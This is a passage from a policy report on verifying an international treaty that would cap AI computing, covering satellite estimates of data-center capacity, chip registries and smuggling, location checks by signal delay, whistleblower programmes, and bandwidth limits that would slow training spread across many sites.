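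Analysts estimate capacity mainly from the cooling system, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of several hundred products uses these measurements to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that the power of the computers. Analysts then infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, and divide the total power by the power each chip draws to get the number of chips.

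Estimating capacity from cooling equipment can be accurate. At another building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave almost exactly the same figure. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, its results fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data, so this range probably overstates the model's accuracy. Overall, Epoch AI judges that an estimate of computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Guessing the wrong type of chip would add further error.

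The bigger mistakes come from misreading the equipment. Epoch AI at first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it mistook one kind of cooling unit for another. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside. Permits and company statements help correct such errors in the United States, but a government hiding a data center would not publish either.

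As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The share detected under a treaty could be higher or lower. An intelligence agency should find more, because Epoch AI is small and concentrates on big, recent, mostly American sites, but hardly any of the owners were trying to hide. Coverage of China is especially thin, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that public data on Chinese computing capacity are a lower bound. Individual Chinese sites can still be measured. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

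Small sites are the main weakness. Epoch AI says that it can easily miss data centers below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city blocks and lack a clear signature. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation replies that images can still support broad estimates of capacity and show when a company's announcements don't match the construction on the ground. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not fully independent.

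Wasil and colleagues are more optimistic about infrared images, because heat is difficult to hide, but they acknowledge that a state could conceal a building and its cooling, or disguise it as another kind of facility that uses a lot of energy. Scher and Thiergart think that a state with the chips could probably hide a site of 5,000 H100s, and that secretly supplying even a few hundred megawatts of power would be feasible. If the cap is 100,000 H100s, a site over the limit needs at least 170 megawatts and is a reasonable target for satellites. If the cap is 5,000, such a site needs 8.6 megawatts and looks like any of hundreds of ordinary data centers, and if the cap is 16, searching for buildings is pointless.

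### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart conclude that a treaty should mainly track chips, because small data centers are easy to hide and because chips are closer to what the treaty regulates. A rule that opened every data center above 5 megawatts to inspection would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, including some that run classified government networks. Most of these sites would contain no AI chips. In 2024, when Scher and Thiergart wrote, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' power consumption. By their count, AI chips depend on fewer than twenty factories. They would still monitor data center construction, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

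Tracking would start at the factory, where inspectors would count the chips produced and enter each one in a registry with its identifier and first owner. Every sale, move, failure and disposal would then require an update. If the registry lists 10,000 chips for a company and inspectors find 9,984, someone has to explain the missing 16, a discrepancy too small for a search for buildings to detect.

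No such registry exists, but US export controls provide some evidence of how well governments can control where chips go. Since October 2022, the United States has banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers nevertheless brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. It would be enough for 132 hidden sites of 5,000 H100s each, or more than 41,000 clusters of 16.

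Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. One was to add up the chips reported missing from legitimate supply chains in indictments or by journalists, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in all, and adjust for false allegations and undetected cases. The other was to estimate how many vendors sell banned chips in China and how much each one sells. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their closeness is encouraging, although both methods draw partly on the same cases. The weakest input is the detection rate, which nobody has measured for AI chips. Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists had discovered between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

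Trade records also suggest large-scale chip smuggling. Between 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Fortune (2025) reported in March that American officials, already worried about this route, had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips.

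Finding individual shipments takes much more work. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that searches public records for illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the discrepancy in the Malaysian trade figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly. Inspectors could use national totals to detect that many chips are missing, but they would need detailed records to learn where any of them went.

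Financial records could supply some of that detail. Wasil and colleagues propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering, and that governments compare the reports with customs data. They also cite Blue Lantern, an American programme in which officials check buyers of exported weapons before and after shipment. Buyers can use shell companies to evade both methods, and neither customs officers nor foreign banks would see chips that a country makes and uses at home. Inspectors would need access to the factories to track those chips.

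The smuggling evidence supports Scher and Thiergart's comparison, but it doesn't justify much confidence in chip tracking as it works today. Investigators traced the missing chips through invoices, customs entries and witnesses, and satellite images played no part in Epoch AI's estimate. But the leaks were enormous compared with a low cap, and evidence arrived slowly. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, including at least $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that prosecutors filed charges over billions of dollars of smuggled chips, apparently in the same case, in March 2026, about ten months after the deliveries.

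A treaty could work better than export controls in some respects. The United States has had no general system for tracking chips after a sale, and it has been trying to keep them from China, which wants them and doesn't forbid their resale. Under a treaty, China would have agreed to count its chips and let inspectors see them. But the smugglers in Epoch AI's cases were companies, brokers and individuals, whereas a government that decided to cheat could use its customs service, military and intelligence agencies to hide the evidence.

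### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip that could prove its location would reduce the need for visits. The leading method uses signal delay. As Transformer describes it, a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to reply with its authenticated identity. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away.

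A cheater can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as its secret key is safe. A slow reply proves very little, since the network may be busy. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be broken, switched off or in a hidden data center. The treaty would therefore have to require owners to keep their chips reachable, and inspectors would have to visit when they weren't.

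Locating chips by signal delay suits export controls better than a capacity cap. An export official needs to know whether a chip has left a country such as Malaysia, but signal delay is too imprecise to show a treaty inspector whether the chip is in the declared building, or whether there are fifteen or fifty others in the next room. Scher and Thiergart see the imprecision as partly an advantage, because a state could show roughly where its chips are without revealing the address of a sensitive site.

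Technology for tracking the location of AI chips has advanced quickly. Google already tracks its own AI chips for security reasons, according to Reuters. Nvidia first developed location software as an optional update. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had demonstrated the software privately. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

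Fleet Intelligence is a program that runs on the customer's servers and sends operating data to Nvidia. It also uses signal delay to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but hasn't disclosed any penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how the location checks in an audit will work.

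Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a world stock of around 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the tool probably reaches about 1% of AI computing capacity. Its coverage doesn't show how well it would withstand an owner who wanted to deceive it. The tool also sends its data to Nvidia, an American chipmaker. That isn't a problem for a company's own compliance programme, but under a treaty, China would hardly accept Nvidia as a neutral judge of where Chinese chips are.

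American law is moving in the same direction. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to include it in the annual defence bill. That bill has passed every year for half a century, but Congress had not yet voted on the final version.

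The act may produce less location tracking than its supporters expect. The March version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signal-based checks and periodic audits, and gives it up to a year to impose a requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives to location signals. If the department required only attestations, the act would add little to the self-reporting that governments already rely on.

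In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could implement them. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more plausible, at least for recent chips and cooperative customers.

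A more fundamental objection, published in Tech Policy Press, is that a chip's location reveals little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. This is a serious problem for export controls, which depend on who uses a chip. It matters less for a capacity cap, which applies regardless of the user, but an inspector would face the same difficulty in determining whether several capped sites are working together.

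### Whistleblowers

A data center needs people to buy and install the chips, maintain the cooling and run the training software, and any of them could report a violation that satellites and registries miss. Wasil and colleagues recommend secure reporting channels, legal protection and rewards. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. It paid $83 million to three people who reported the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch.

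The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected for chip export violations, protect them from retaliation, and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval when the Senate passed it.

Rewards for informants work best when the suspect is a company and the government wants to find violations. If the government itself is the violator, an informant risks prison or worse and needs a way to reach foreign inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular, in-person interviews with employees, so that talking to an inspector doesn't in itself mark someone as an informant. But inspectors can interview only people they know about, so a small project is easier to hide. A hidden site with 5,000 chips needs suppliers,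 electricians and technicians, while two or three trusted engineers could run a cluster of sixteen chips.

### Chips already in circulation

A registry that began today would cover new chips from the factory onward, but it would have to rely on owners to declare the chips they already have. Inspectors could compare those declarations with past production and sales records. Those records are incomplete, as the width of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips (290,000 to 1.6 million) shows. Some mismatches would also be innocent, because chips fail, companies go bankrupt, and equipment changes hands without much paperwork.

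Remote checks would help least with this older stock. The Chip Security Act covers chips that companies export or transfer after its requirements take effect. TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence supports the generation that includes the H100, but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for the two generations after it. Others have demonstrated location checks on H100s, so the hardware may not be the obstacle. But someone would have to find the chips and persuade their owners to install the software, and owners with something to hide would refuse.

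If inspectors accounted for 99% of the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, about 220,000 would still be missing. This gap would be worrying but limited under a treaty that capped sites at 100,000 H100s, because satellites might expose any site above the cap. If the limit were sixteen H100s, the missing capacity would be enough for nearly 14,000 undeclared clusters of that size.

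## Why does a capacity cap need a networking limit?

A capacity cap applies to each site separately, but an owner can use several sites to train one model. The capacity available for that training run is:

effective capacity = cap per site × number of sites × efficiency

Efficiency is the speed of the linked sites as a share of the speed the same chips would reach in one building. Suppose an owner has sixty sites with sixteen H100s each, the most the draft treaty would allow at one site without monitoring. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, one site would take five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, while all sixty linked at perfect efficiency would take about a month.

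Ansari calls dividing a run this way "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting payments to evade money-laundering rules. Rahman (2026) simulated the strategy in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that sites below the draft treaty's limit could together exceed every training threshold adopted or proposed so far.

Lowering the cap makes it more trouble to spread chips across sites, but it doesn't limit the total. If the cap were halved to eight H100s, the owner could reach the same total with 120 sites instead of sixty. A networking limit reduces how efficiently the sites work together. If slow links cut efficiency to one sixtieth, the sixty sites together would do only as much work as one site alone.

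### Why the sites have to exchange data

Without links between the sites, the owner could still run all sixty for a month, but would end up with sixty separate models, each trained on less than 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Averaging their parameters wouldn't reliably combine what they had learned. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. Two copies may descend into parallel valleys, and their average, the point halfway between them, may be on top of the hill that separates the valleys.

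Sites that train a single model together have to divide the work and exchange results as they go. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much data has to move under each way of dividing the work.

In data parallelism, the ordinary kind of training, every site has its own copy of the model and the sites combine their gradients at every step. Each site processes a different part of the batch (the text used in one step), but the amount of data it sends per step depends only on the model's size.

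A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters and passes the results to the next. Tensor parallelism gives each site a slice of every layer. Each site can then calculate only part of a layer's result, and the sites must add their parts together before the next layer can start. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released Meta model with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers, so training it this way would take at least 252 exchanges in sequence, one per layer on the way up the stack and one on the way down. If each exchange between distant sites took 10 milliseconds, the chips would wait 2.5 seconds for every portion of text, even if the data took no time to send.

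In pipeline parallelism, one site holds the first few layers, another holds the next few, and so on. The sites pass along activations, which are the numbers that a layer produces for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Corrections of the same size later travel back the other way. The traffic is fairly light, but sites sit idle while they wait for work from their neighbours. With n sites and a batch divided into m portions, the idle share of the time in a simple schedule is:

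idle share = (n − 1) / (n − 1 + m)

With sixty sites and a batch divided into sixty portions, each site is idle about half the time. Dividing the batch into 600 portions reduces the idle time to 9%. More elaborate schedules can remove it, but they need extra memory.

The table shows how much data one site would send in each case, at 2 bytes per number. It assumes steps of 16 million tokens, as in Llama's training, and only two sites in the tensor and pipeline cases.

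| Method | What a site sends | Data for Llama 3.1 405B | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradient, once per step | 810 GB per step | 810 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, at every layer | 8 MB per token | 132,000 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations, at the boundary between sites | 33 KB per token | 520 GB |

Tensor parallelism is practical inside a server or between closely linked servers, but it is hopeless between buildings with ordinary connections. An owner of many small sites would therefore rely on data parallelism, pipeline parallelism or a mixture. (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also describe expert parallelism, for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. Its messages resemble those of a pipeline.)

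### How long the exchanges take

In data parallelism, a model with P parameters has a gradient of 2P bytes. Traffic per site is lowest when each site sends its gradient to a central server and receives back the average gradient, which is the same size. With sixty sites and Llama's gradient, that server would have to receive 49 terabytes and send another 49 terabytes per exchange.

Operators usually avoid this bottleneck by having the groups of chips combine gradients among themselves, which increases the traffic per group. If N groups each hold one number, at least N − 1 messages must be sent before any group has the total, and at least N − 1 more before they all have it. That is nearly two messages per group, so each group sends and receives about 4P bytes. The calculations below use the lower figure of 2P, which favours the owner.

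A gradient of 2P bytes is 16P bits, so the time to send it is:

transfer time = 16P / link speed in bits per second

The next table gives this time for Llama's 810 GB over a single link. The last column gives the total time for all the exchanges in a run of 10^24 FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at 16 million tokens per step the run has about 25,700 steps.

| Speed of the site's link | One gradient, one way | All exchanges in the run |
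|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 16 seconds | 4.8 days |
| 1 Gb/s | 1.8 hours | 5.3 years |
| 100 Mb/s | 18 hours | 53 years |
| 1 Mb/s | 75 days | 5,300 years |

Sixteen H100s don't have enough memory to train a model of this size, but the totals also apply to smaller models. A model with a fifth of the parameters has a gradient a fifth as large and needs five times as many steps to use the same number of FLOP.

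At 1 Gb/s, the speed of a fast home connection, sixty sites would need at least 5.3 years just to exchange gradients, slightly longer than one site would need to complete the whole run alone. Adding more sites would not help, because each would still have to send a full gradient at every step. To finish in a month, every site would need to send and receive about 63 Gb/s continuously. That rate is easy to reach inside a data center, where a group of 128 H100s has about 128 ports of 400 Gb/s each and could in principle send the 810 GB gradient in a fraction of a second.

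The owner could reduce the traffic without abandoning ordinary training methods, for example by processing more text in each step so that the run has fewer steps. But beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text barely improves the gradient, and the computing spent on it is largely wasted. Sixteen million tokens per step is already a generous assumption for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

Combining methods works better. The owner could arrange the sixty sites in ten groups of six, each holding one copy of the 405-billion-parameter model as a pipeline. Each site would then exchange gradients only for its own sixth of the model and pass activations only for its group's tenth of the text. On 1 Gb/s links, the traffic for the whole run would take about 1.6 years instead of 5.3. The owner would gain something, but the sixty sites would do the work of only about three. On 1 Mb/s links, the same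 arrangement would take nearly 1,600 years.

Scher and Thiergart also tested a pure pipeline, using a hypothetical model whose unusually narrow layers produce only 5,000 activations per token. At 2 bytes per activation, a 1 Mb/s link can carry the activations for 12.5 tokens per second. By comparison, Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second. Scher and Thiergart caution that layer width grows more slowly than total parameters, so pipelines become relatively more attractive for very large models.

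### What inference sends

If the whole model fits inside a pod, only the tokens in users' requests and the model's answers cross the pod's boundary. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and compression could greatly reduce that number.

Scher and Thiergart start from Meta's report that sixteen chips running Llama could read about 5,000 tokens of input per second. They use this figure because it is higher than the rate for writing answers, which is about 1,000 tokens per second on the same number of chips. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 chips would read 40,000 tokens, or 85 KB, per second. In training, the pod would have to send an 810 GB gradient every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s, which is 1.5 million times the traffic of inference. Their weakest assumption is probably the scaling from sixteen chips to 128, because larger pods can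 handle more tokens per chip, but the estimate would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude to change the conclusion.

A 1 Mb/s link carries 125 KB/s, so this pod could serve text to users without interruption but would need 75 days to send a single gradient. Loading the model over the link would also take 75 days, since a model is as large as its gradient. A limit that low would need an exception for loading.

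### Checking the estimate for DeepSeek-R1

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) makes a similar comparison for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised the project, so it isn't independent of the earlier calculation.

At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient is 1.342 terabytes. A node that sends and receives this much every ten seconds handles about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, which the paper rounds down to 10^11. For inference, the paper assumes a unit of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second at 2 bytes per token, for a total of 1.44 million bytes per second, or roughly 10^6. The arithmetic is correct, but the rounding understates the gap between training and inference, which is about 190,000 to one on these assumptions instead of 100,000 to one.

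Published measurements support the assumed speed of inference. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, measured 11,532 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's GB200 and 12,534 on the GB300. Nvidia lists 1.18 million tokens per second for 72 of its newer Vera Rubin chips, or about 16,400 per chip. The older H100 is much slower, with a highest figure of 1,376 in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*. The Vera Rubin figure would raise inference traffic to 2.4 MB/s, which is still negligible compared with training traffic.

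The estimate also assumes that a whole running copy of the model sits inside the limit. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running DeepSeek on twelve servers with eight H100s each. Because parts of the model sat on different servers, the servers had to exchange activations as well as tokens. A strict limit around each server would have obstructed this legitimate use, while mostly requests and answers would have crossed a limit around all twelve.

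The other assumptions are about the gradient, the step length and how the model is trained. The table shows how changing one of them affects the ratio of training traffic to inference traffic.

| Change to the estimate | Training traffic relative to inference |
|---|---|
| None | 190,000 times |
| 1 byte per parameter in the gradient | 93,000 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of R1 | 68,000 times |
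| 60 seconds per step | 31,000 times |
| Training only 1% of the parameters | 1,900 times |
| Exchanging every 100 steps, with 100-fold compression | 19 times |

SemiAnalysis measured DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at up to 65,387 tokens per second per chip, which would raise inference traffic to 9.4 MB/s for 72 chips. The model's larger gradient would also raise training traffic, partly offsetting that increase. Even with 60-second steps and 1 byte per parameter, training V4 Pro would need over 5,000 times as much traffic as inference.

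The most important assumption is that the owner trains all the parameters and exchanges full gradients at every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their comparison mainly describes this kind of training. They leave to later work a full analysis of fine-tuning methods that adjust only a small fraction of the parameters, and of reinforcement learning, which spends much of its computing on inference.

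The last row of the table is based on Scher and Thiergart's rough estimate of how much low-communication training could reduce traffic. They multiplied the savings from two separate techniques, which they admit is imprecise, partly because the compression results came from fine-tuning. If the savings did combine that well for DeepSeek V4 Pro, training would need only about seven times as much traffic as inference. A limit just high enough for inference would then slow training about sevenfold, but Scher and Thiergart want a hundredfold slowdown.

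## Where should a networking limit apply, and how low must it be?

A networking limit could apply to each chip, to a pod, to a facility's external connection, or to ordinary internet service. The choice determines which kind of training the limit obstructs and who bears the burden.

| Where the limit applies | What it would obstruct | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | Linking chips into fast clusters | Chipmakers and all their customers, including those who never train a model |
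| The pod | Training one model across pods, even in the same building | Operators of AI data centers, especially for images, video or scientific work |
| The facility's outside connection | Training one model across several sites | Everyone who uses the site's services |
| Ordinary internet service | Joining small clusters in homes and offices | The general public |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses a networking figure, 25 gigabits per second (Gb/s), to help decide which chips count as one cluster, not to cap traffic in any of these places. Suppose a company has ten H100s in each of two buildings. If a 40 Gb/s link joins them, they form one cluster of twenty, which is above the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters, so the company has to declare them and accept monitoring. Governments would have to list each cluster's interconnects in a register and update it every 90 days,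 but the draft sets no maximum speed for them. As a cap on traffic, 25 Gb/s would be weak, because a link at that speed could carry the 810 GB gradient of Llama 3.1 405B in just over four minutes.

### Limits built into the chip

The United States has already tried limiting bandwidth at the chip level. In October 2022, it restricted exports to China of chips that met several conditions, including a total input and output bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). A chip with slower links could still be exported, however fast its arithmetic. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were essentially the A100 and H100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 600 and 900 GB/s, respectively. Both kept their full speed at 16-bit precision.

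In October 2023, the government dropped the bandwidth condition and relied on performance measures instead. Even chips not meant for data centers fell under the rule if they had a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The A800 has a TPP of 4,992 and the H800 has 15,824, so slower links no longer kept either chip outside the controls.

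CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the Biden administration's export controls, concludes that officials relied too heavily on interconnect speed. Manufacturers could understate it or sell chips whose interconnect speed customers could change later. Officials also underestimated how far buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, even if very inefficiently.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s in under two months. Scher and colleagues estimate that this run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what their draft would allow. So a limit of a few hundred gigabytes per second on each chip doesn't prevent training on that scale.

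DeepSeek's success is much weaker evidence about stricter limits. The H800's 400 GB/s, or 200 GB/s in each direction, is 1.6 million times the rate that Scher and Thiergart suggest for an entire pod. Nvidia had also complied by slowing the links inside a server, and buyers could still connect servers with ordinary data-center networks. DeepSeek didn't publish a matching run on H100s, so outsiders can't tell how much time or money it lost to the slower links.

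In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a different kind of chip-level limit called a "fixed set". As Sarbakysh and Moskvin summarise it, the manufacturer would connect a small group of chips tightly and make it hard to connect them to any others. The chips in a fixed set could exchange data quickly enough to run a large model, but a buyer of a thousand sets couldn't easily combine them into one big cluster.

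*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly proposes that chips connect only to chips on an approved list. This is meant to make smuggled chips less useful, and the proposal doesn't claim perfect security. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests that fixed sets of chips and restricted bandwidth could help exporters meet security conditions.

A fixed set's main advantage over a limit in the network is that it is harder to undo. If a government leaves a treaty, its engineers can replace cables and switches in days, but altering the chips should take longer. However, the manufacturer has to choose the size of the set years before anyone knows how large future models will be. Fixed sets also would not restrict the millions of chips companies already own, and a determined state could build its own unrestricted chips over a few decades.

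### Limits around a pod

Scher and Thiergart adapted the fixed set for existing chips. Operators would divide a data center into pods and put special networking equipment at each pod's boundary. Chips inside a pod could exchange data at 400 Gb/s or more, while the pod's connection to everything else would normally run at about 1 Mb/s. A physical switch would allow the faster speed at times. The aim is to make a large training run take about 100 times as long as it would on the same chips with fast links throughout.

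Their example calculation starts with the size of the pod. During most of Llama's training, Meta used groups of 128 H100s, each with its own copy of the model, so they take 128 chips as the size of a pod. They then look for a limit that lies between two rates:

traffic of inference < limit ≤ traffic of training / desired slowdown

The estimate for inference is deliberately high so that the limit doesn't obstruct lawful use. It is 85 KB/s, the rate at which a pod of 128 chips would take in data while reading at full speed. Writing answers requires only 17 KB/s of outgoing data.

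They check the result against Llama's training, in which a group of 128 chips read 16 passages of 8,192 tokens every 6.2 seconds. At 17 bits per token, that is 278 KB per step, or 45 KB/s. The groups are the right size for the comparison, but training on a token takes about three times as many operations as reading it during inference. A pod that used its chips as efficiently for inference as Meta did for training could therefore read three times as fast, and would need 135 KB/s.

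For training, they want a low estimate of the bandwidth needed, because a violator would use the available methods that need the least. Ordinary training uses 131 GB/s. They divide this by 10,000, their rough allowance for low-communication training, to get 13.1 MB/s, or 8.1 GB every 620 seconds.

Slowing this training a hundredfold means allowing no more than 131 KB/s. The limit therefore has to lie between 85 and 131 KB/s, and Scher and Thiergart choose 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s). If inference needs 135 KB/s, as the adjusted estimate suggests, no limit could allow it and still slow training a hundredfold unless operators compress the text. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could help a great deal. They present the result as an illustration that leaves out future training methods and proprietary infrastructure, and say that a real limit would require extensive work with AI developers.

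Newer hardware makes it harder to choose a limit. The 1.4 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for 72 recent chips running DeepSeek-R1 is over ten times the proposed limit. They suggest either a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s, which an operator with unusual needs could negotiate, or a hard limit of 1 MB/s. A busy pod of 72 recent chips would exceed even the top of the default range (10 Mb/s, or 1.25 MB/s). They chose these figures to suit a test cluster of four older chips, where inference produced far less traffic.

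The table compares these limits with 1 Gb/s, the figure in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. The inference column uses the 72-chip estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and the training columns use the figures for Llama on 128 H100s. The results are rough because the estimate and the figures describe different hardware.

| Limit per pod | Share of full inference speed | Slowdown of ordinary training | Slowdown with 10,000 times less traffic |
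|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 9% | 1,000,000 times | 105 times |
| 1 MB/s | 69% | 130,000 times | 13 times |
| 10 Mb/s | 87% | 105,000 times | 10 times |
| 1 Gb/s | 100% | 1,000 times | none |

Any limit in the table would stop ordinary training across pods. If a violator can cut traffic 10,000-fold, only the lowest limit achieves the hundredfold slowdown. That limit would leave a modern pod with about a tenth of its capacity for inference, though compressing the text to a fifth of its size would raise that share to a little over 40%. Negotiators would have to decide how much lawful use to give up to guard against training methods that nobody has yet fully demonstrated.

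Lucid Computing, a verification technology company, avoids such a low limit by also relying on other restrictions. Its pod is a single cabinet of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Lucid estimates that a cabinet reading text at full speed needs 5 to 6 MB/s, including encryption and formatting overhead, but that image-heavy requests could need 30 to 60 MB/s. A limit of 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s, would be more than enough for either.

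The design relies on training needing much more memory than inference. Lucid Computing considers a violator training a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size it estimates for Anthropic's Fable. Training would require about 480 terabytes of memory, while a cabinet has 30.5 terabytes, including the slower memory attached to its ordinary processors. The violator would therefore have to split the model across at least sixteen cabinets, which would have to pass activations to each other.

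A router would then send every incoming message to a cabinet chosen at random. Only about one cabinet in sixteen would hold the part of the model that a given message was meant for, so the violator would have to send each message about sixteen times on average. Lucid Computing calculates that the run would take at least 350 times as long as usual.

That figure is probably too high. The calculation, which the company produced with an AI research tool, uses a peak speed of 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for each cabinet. That is Nvidia's figure with sparsity, which is twice the speed without it. Correcting this would reduce the slowdown to about 185 times, still above the hundredfold target. The slowdown also depends on inspectors controlling which cabinets sit behind which router. If the operator could put all the cabinets with the same part of the model behind one router, random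 delivery would be no obstacle, and Lucid Computing estimates that the slowdown could be as low as 25 times.

More importantly, the design doesn't cover models small enough to train inside one cabinet. If training takes 8 bytes per parameter, as Lucid Computing assumes, a cabinet's 13.5 terabytes of fast memory could hold a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters. The company says the router and the bandwidth limit would still prevent several cabinets from training such a model together efficiently. Nobody has yet built or attacked the system, and that claim seems doubtful for low-communication training. Each cabinet would need the same averaged update, so a randomly chosen cabinet would often be a useful destination.

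### How large a pod can be

However low the limit is, it has no effect on training that stays inside a pod. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, 128 H100s perform about 5.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s. They can reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's maximum, in about seven and a half months without sending any data outside the pod.

| One pod training alone | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
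|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 128 H100s | 7.5 months | 6 years | 63 years |
| 72 GB300 chips | 5 months | 4 years | 44 years |

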